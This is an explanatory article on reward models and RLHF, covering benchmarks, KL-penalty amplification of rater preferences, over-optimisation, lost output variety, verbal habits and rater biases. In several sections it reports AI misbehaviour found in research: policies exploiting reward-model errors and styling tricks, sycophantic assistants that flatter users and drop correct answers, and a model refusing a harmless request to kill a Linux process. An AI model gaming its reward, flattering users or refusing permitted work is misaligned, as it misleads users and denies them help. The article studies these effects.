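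A written assessment can still give the wrong reasons for a correct verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its written assessment bases the choice on bullet points being easier to scan. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness.

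Developers usually train generative reward models only to get the verdict right, which can make the reasoning worse. In experiments by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, training on verdicts alone raised the share of correct verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the share of correct judgments on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The model could pick a winner on length or style and then write criteria to support its choice. To prevent this, the researchers trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the final verdict, and rewarded the main model for agreeing with that model's judgments. Together with guidance on choosing criteria, this raised the share of correct verdicts to 76.7% and the share of correct judgments on criteria to 65.8%.

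In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep superficial criteria out of the training examples. They had a language model list the differences between two answers and mark length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt had asked for them. The model then wrote criteria from this list without access to the answers. The method suits factual questions better than poems, which raters may be judging on style.

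### How researchers test reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons it has not trained on, counting how often it scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench* (2024), the first public test of this kind, consists of prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. Five of the six parts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as writing without the letter u. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version. The best one in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2, which outputs only a number, averaged 84.1% but scored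 only 66.3% on precise instructions.

The sixth part, Ties, comes closest to testing taste. A request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. Malik and colleagues therefore check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right ones. If it isn't, training might push the policy towards one colour more strongly than towards being correct.

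RewardBench 2 avoids labels that depend on personal preference, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a reward model judges prose. WritingPreferenceBench tests that separately. Other researchers have built tests for particular uses, including *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) for the preferences of individual users and *PRMB* (2026) for long counselling conversations.

### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

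In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) gave an early account of a problem they call objective mismatch. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy, or that a policy with a higher reward will do better in other tests, but developers tend to assume both. The paper is mainly an argument, supported by examples such as a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

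They also reported that reward models usually reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Some of this error is unavoidable. If 73% of people prefer the rocket story, a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice will still mispredict 27% of individual labels.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. RewardBench 2 scores tracked results better, at least for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with 16 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it picked, where 1 would be a perfect match.

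The test was much worse at predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Low scores on RewardBench 2 somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different line of language models than the policy. The specialised tests have not solved this problem. The rank correlation between scores on *Personalized RewardBench* and results after PPO was only 0.37, although this was higher than for two rival tests. The correlation for *PRMB* reached 0.70, but this was with results from best-of-N sampling, and quality was measured by similarity to a counsellor's reply.

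Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation for part of the difference. Accuracy and best-of-N sampling depend only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, training has only a weak signal for changing the policy. They measure this spread by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. They prove that training becomes extremely slow when this variance is very low, however accurate the reward model is.

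They confirmed this in an experiment in which another reward model stood in for human judgment. A reward model with perfect accuracy but little variance improved the policy more slowly than models that were right about two-thirds of the time on the policy's own answers. Accuracy still matters in longer training, when a policy is more likely to exploit a reward model's errors. Accuracy also depended on the source of the test answers. Of the five reward models they trained, the one trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate on such answers, at 76%, but the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59%.

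Reward models with equal accuracy can also differ in how sound their reasons are. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with two generative reward models that scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. The collapsed policy's reward model had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other. Across the reward models they tried, the quality of the trained policy had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with the share of verdicts that were correct for sound reasons. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

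Better reward models often produce better policies. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), replacing an older reward model with the one that topped RewardBench 2 raised a policy's average on four chat tests from 31.6 to 40.9. But two other reward models in the same experiment, with almost identical RewardBench 2 scores (75.3 and 75.5), produced policies averaging 34.4 and 38.2. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than download the reward model itself.

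## How training turns a slight preference into a fixed habit

Reinforcement learning can make a language model use one style of answer much more often than the raters' preferences would suggest. If 60% of raters prefer one of two styles, the trained model may use that style 98% of the time, even when the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly.

### The objective and its solution

Developers train the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

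average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer written by the policy π, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the model the policy started from. The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely wrote. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

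The best possible policy has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. This policy is optimal because the objective for a prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy cannot affect Z(x), and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π*, so the objective is largest there.

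Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the pressure towards uniformity to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that pressure. The paper proposes dividing an answer's reward by the probability that the policy gives it. Common answers then earn less each time, and the policy ends up giving answers in proportion to their rewards.

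### From 60% to 98%

Suppose the starting model writes half its answers in a plain style and half in an ornate one. The styles are equally good in other respects, and 60% of raters prefer the ornate one. A reward model that reproduces this majority scores the ornate style higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of the ornate style by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 to the power of 1/β. With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the model writes ornately 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer that style. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes ornately 98% of the time.

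The result reflects a trade-off between reward and penalty. Moving from an even split to ornate answers every time raises the average score by half of 0.405, or about 0.20, and creates a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.69, which is more than the gain. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07, so the policy gives ornate answers nearly every time.

The same calculation for other majorities gives these shares of answers in the preferred style:

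| Raters who prefer the style | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A developer could preserve the raters' proportions by setting β to 1, but the same β applies to everything the raters judge. Suppose half the starting answers contain an error, and 75% of raters notice it and prefer the correct version. With β = 1, the trained model would still make the error a quarter of the time. A β of 0.1 would nearly eliminate both the error and the plain style. Low values are common in research. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used 0.05, following Stiennon and colleagues.

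The example assumes that the reward model has learned the 60% exactly, that all answers in one style get the same score, that raters' preferences are the same for every prompt, and that training reaches the best policy. A run that stops early leaves a weaker habit. The result also depends on the scale of the scores and the starting mix of answers. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two developers' values of β are comparable only if their scores are on the same scale. If only 10% of the starting answers were ornate, the share at β = 0.1 would be 87%.

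Repeated training compounds the effect. If a developer trains at β = 0.2, uses the result as the new starting model and trains again in the same way, the odds after the second round are also 58 to 1.

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to a few answers, and researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability under the penalty, and concludes that collapse cannot occur. *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse*, a set of notes on a 2025 paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, presents lost variety as the correct solution to the objective. Both positions are consistent with the formula. In the example, the plain style still appears in about one answer in 59, as the proof requires, but a user who asks three or four times would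 probably not see it.

### The same solution without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If that policy follows from the scores, the scores can be worked out from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Developers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two scores. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. For two answers A and B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then:

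σ(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

Developers adjust the policy until these predictions fit the raters' choices, using the same kind of loss as for a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains that this pursues the same objective as RLHF. The method also exaggerates preferences to the same degree. A prediction of a 60% majority requires a difference of 0.405 inside σ. With β = 0.1, the log odds must therefore change by 4.05, which again means 58 to 1.

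According to Interconnects, DPO in practice makes the token sequences in chosen answers more likely and those in rejected answers less likely. In most of the popular open datasets of 2024, a model such as GPT-4 chose between the answers, and it tended to favour those like its own. Training on these choices moved other models towards its style. The KL penalty did not stop this, because developers measure divergence only on the training data, and a model has enough parameters to change a great deal outside that data.

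### When a higher score means a worse answer

The 60% example holds even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Real reward models do make them, and training steers the policy towards answers that they score too highly. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

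Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth of these for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on the rest, and then tuned policies to score well on the smaller models.

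The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-N sampling, it followed d(a − bd). This second curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, so a developer who goes twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the scores with up to 60,000.

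Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times did not. A larger policy started from better answers and gained less, but it reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy diverged, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

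They also considered whether random error could explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus random noise, choosing answers with high scores partly means choosing answers whose noise happened to be high, so quality rises more slowly than the score. Under their simple assumptions about the noise, though, quality never falls. The reward models must therefore have had errors of another kind, such as rewarding features that accompany good answers in ordinary text but not in the unusual text that heavy training produces.

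Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a formula for its effect. It adds that researchers have seldom asked how much divergence a given set of comparisons can support, which a developer buying comparisons in batches would want to know.

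### Lost variety

Kirk and colleagues tested whether RLHF reduces variety by comparing two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained to summarise Reddit posts. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had RLHF based on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. Each model wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

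Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though much less so. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that the model applies a general style whatever the prompt. When they used the same reward model for best-of-16 sampling, variety across posts was as high as before, or higher, in both wording and meaning, so the reward model cannot be the whole cause.

Some of Kirk and colleagues' results fit the theory poorly. According to the formula, a higher β should keep the policy closer to the starting model and preserve more variety. When they raised β, both variety and quality fell. They don't know why, but the result shows that actual training can end up far from the ideal solution. They also found no meaningful loss of variety in initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, which they attribute to measures designed for short texts. RLHF improved answer quality,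 including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, so developers had a reason to accept some loss of variety.

Training on example answers, the stage before preference training, also reduces variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied the poems of Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, were after each stage. The score is 100% minus the average similarity between poems written for the same prompt. The base model scored 45.4%, the version trained on example answers 20.8%, and the version then trained on preferences with DPO 10.8%. The examples accounted for the larger drop, and DPO roughly halved the remaining variety.

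Training on examples does not necessarily have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety toward that of its examples, depending on the model and the data. Preference optimisation more consistently tends to reduce variety, and the causes the paper describes persist as the preference data grow. This matches the 60% example, where more comparisons would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the trained model would still use the style 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

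Some of the lost variety may have had little value. A base model's poems can differ because some go off topic. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts variety only among answers that meet a quality threshold. The drop from 45.4% to 10.8% doesn't show whether the lost poems were good or bad.

When a model is asked to choose at random, every option is equally good, so differences in quality can't explain a preference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested tuned models by asking them to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls produced the same one. On some prompts, the favourite led by odds of over a million to one. The paper attributes this to post-training meant to make models follow instructions.

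### Raters' preference for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the lost variety comes from what they call typicality bias in the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour conventional text even when a less conventional answer is just as good.

One study looked for a preference for typical answers in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. It took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. More typical answers got higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

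If a reward model learns this bias, its score is the answer's true value plus α log π_ref(y|x). Putting that into the solution gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Training thus raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, which widens every gap between them. Suppose the starting model tells one coffee joke twice as often as another, and the two are equally funny. If α and β are both 0.1, γ is 2 and the odds grow from 2:1 to 4:1. If γ is 5, they grow to 32:1. The first joke gains because raters favor it for its familiarity.

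There is good evidence that the bias exists, but its size is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their value of 0.57 can't be used in it directly. Two equally correct answers can also differ in other ways. A typical answer may be easier to follow, in which case raters who prefer it are rewarding a real merit.

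Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with five requests for a coffee joke, all of which produced the joke about coffee getting "mugged". Three stories that had to begin "Without a goodbye" all opened with a woman named Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold. When the researchers asked for five answers with a probability for each, the answers varied more. They conclude that the tuned model can still produce the other answers but rarely does when asked for only one.

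Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. On a scale of 1 to 4, people rated the variety of pairs of jokes at an average of 1.83 for requests for a single joke, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the probabilities made a bigger difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two kinds of list on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain list covered 92.8% of the possibilities and a list with probabilities covered 87.2%. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

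### Similar answers from different models

If developers use similar data and methods, their models might also converge. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

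In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write metaphors about time. They reported two main clusters of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, questioned what these numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that gave different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

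They also found no second cluster of answers comparing time to a weaver. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river metaphor and 13.6% used the weaver, and some gave several metaphors. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters more cautiously, as two prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture, and note that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

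Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and human writers might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The studies also don't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of shared pretraining text or training on other models' answers, which Jiang and colleagues mention as possible causes.

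### Overused words

People noticed that chat assistants overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback is responsible. They gave the base and tuned versions of Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and asked each model to continue them. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. For "underscore" as a verb, the figures were 124.9 and 4.3. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the abstracts' human authors had.

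Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs, matched for length, in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They removed versions containing "delve" and 20 other notorious words, because readers had begun to react against them. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, from poorer countries where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters in such countries. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of these favored the version with more of the overused words.

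If this preference is real, training could enlarge it. For a model that starts with an even split, 52.4% becomes 72% at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.05. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. They report this result as significant because they compare the preference with zero instead of 50%.

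The explanation also fits poorly for "nuanced", the word that increased most. Participants chose the wordier version in 46.6% of cases when it contained "nuanced" and in 54.5% of cases in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that by 2025 participants may have recognised the word as a sign of machine writing. Even so, the experiment does not show that Llama uses "nuanced" because raters liked it.

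### OpenAI's goblins

A company can trace a habit more directly by using its own training records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase continued in later models.

The first clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

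OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit spread. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality as with it. Model-written answers containing goblins then ended up in the supervised fine-tuning data, which made the next model more likely to mention them. The same data contained a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

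OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to its coding tool, Codex.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because OpenAI could examine the reward itself. It shows that a small bonus for a playful style can become a habit in unrelated answers. OpenAI does not say whether the reward was based on human raters' choices, so the case leaves open whether raters' preferences led to the bonus.

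### Other explanations for verbal habits

Pretraining text is one possible source of a model's habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the "not X but Y" construction, in which a writer rejects one description to emphasise another. Advertising copy and motivational posts are full of it, and models learn from vast amounts of both. The paper identifies RLHF as the probable main cause, but presents this as an inference because it compared tuned models with people, not with base models. Juzek and Ward did compare a tuned model with its base model, though for single words. Llama's base model hardly used "nuanced", so pretraining alone cannot explain the tuned model's frequent use of it.

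Example answers are harder to rule out, because Llama's tuned version had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO, and either stage could have introduced the words. Juzek and Ward reply that no one has shown that fine-tuning on instructions causes such overuse. But fine-tuning accounted for the larger drop in the variety of Tülu's poems, and OpenAI found mentions of goblins in its own examples. Researchers could settle much of this by counting words after each stage of training an open model such as Tülu 3, whose developers have released the intermediate versions.

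Another explanation is that raters learned to value formal English at school. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a Kenyan writer who says ChatGPT writes like him. To prepare for a national exam, he and his classmates memorised "wow words" and learned to open with a proverb. If raters with similar schooling reward similar prose, a model trained on their choices will write it. Juzek and Ward note that follow-up research has not confirmed an earlier suggestion that the overused words are more common in these raters' dialects. Their own experiment cannot settle the question because it had no comparison group from elsewhere.

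The raters' age could also matter. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chat assistants appeared, so the models may have sped up a change that younger writers had begun.

The cause may instead be the rating task. Someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, wherever they went to school. Astral Codex Ten argues similarly about fiction that striking images and neat contrasts are easy to produce and impress a hurried reader, but become tiresome when they appear every few sentences. A rater may like one such answer, but a regular user sees hundreds and may tire of them. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs of answers to raters of different ages in several countries, and by varying how long they have to read and how many similar answers they have already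 seen.

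## What raters reward that is not quality, and what they cannot see

Raters tend to favour answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, more confident or more agreeable, often when they are no better. These preferences are usually slight, but training can amplify them. Raters also miss errors they lack the time or knowledge to check, and they cannot tell while rating whether an answer will still seem helpful a week later.

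### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: long answers to general questions, judged by people (WebGPT); technical answers, ranked by upvotes; and conversations, labeled by machine. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230, the average technical answer from 203 to 257, and the average conversational answer from 59 to 94.

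To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, gains among answers of similar length made up only 2% of the total gain. Few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, and the share rose to 15%. With the ordinary penalty, the share was 53% for the technical answers and 27% for the conversations.

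They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Judges preferred the model trained with this reward to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. The results on the other two datasets were just as close.

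The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have favoured length themselves, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

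In all three sets, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models relied on length far more than that small difference suggests. On WebGPT, the correlation between the reward model's score and the answer's length was 0.72.

Removing the length bias from the data also removed much of what the reward model had learned. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Augmenting the training data worked better. It lowered the correlation to 0.35, and accuracy was 62.5%.

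Changes to the reinforcement learning stage had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and judges liked them about as much as the long ones. In the conversations, the same change shortened answers by only 12 tokens, and judges preferred the shorter answers just 41% of the time. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward, which *Rufus-Air* later did as well, made training fail on two of the three datasets.

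### Formatting and opening words

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. A policy can easily exploit this, because adding bullet points is simpler than improving an argument. The paper also shows that a reward model can learn a significant formatting bias even when less than 1% of its training data is biased. A developer who cleans most of a dataset may therefore still end up with a biased reward model.

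The simplest correction is to remove the formatting before anyone judges the text. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade essays. When they noticed that headings and section marks were influencing the model, they stripped out the markup and had it grade the plain text. This is reasonable for essays, but removing the numbered steps from a recipe makes it harder to follow.

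Another approach is to compare versions of the same answer that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a language model to make answers vaguer, so that they touched on many considerations without explaining any. The model then rewrote each vague version to be concrete at roughly the same length, so length cannot explain why a judge prefers the vague one.

The opening words of an answer can also change its score. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tests this with short openings that present the speaker as a man, a woman or a member of a racial group. Reward models trained on SHP, a collection of human answers from Reddit, scored answers with the "woman" opening higher than those with the "man" opening or no opening. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers scored answers highest with no opening, perhaps because a personal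 introduction sounds odd coming from a machine.

The results for race were noisier and also depended on the data. Openings that presented the speaker as Black tended to do best with the Reddit-trained models and worst with the others. Since the direction of the bias varies, a developer cannot correct it with a fixed bonus or penalty. Adding copies of each comparison with the openings swapped to the training data would be safer, because the opening would no longer predict which answer won.

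### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to mark 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and another group to rate their overall quality from one to five by their own standards. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misreporting the source text lowered it much less. Raters can spot a refusal at a glance but have to look up a fact to check it. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested judges with deliberately flawed answers and found that they penalized answers less for factual errors than for bad grammar or being too short.

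Hosking and colleagues then tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave several models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively or cautiously, and had crowd workers rate the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

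Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness caused the higher quality ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Complex language correlated with quality at 0.53, and raters had some justification for favoring it, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which had not had the same kind of training. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

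One way to correct this is to have raters check facts. The researchers' own checks found errors that the crowd had missed, but such checking is slow. Adding a question about accuracy to the rating form is quicker but less reliable. Crowd workers rated answers as less factual when the answers had been written for a different prompt from the one shown, even though the instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their general impression of an answer had affected their judgment of its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated raters or combining several people's judgments, but did not test either.

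### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more favourable feedback on an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 was the most extreme, wrongly admitting to a mistake on 98% of questions.

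To test whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human judgments. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these descriptions. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

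The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The reward model did better when the correction included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeable answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred corrections with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so their mistakes came from persuasion rather than flattery. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts for its high reward.

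Human preferences were only part of the cause of sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced some forms, and reduced them further when the researchers added a request for truthful answers before each conversation the reward model scored.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreeing with a user is often right. They had a language model grade how strongly the answers in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

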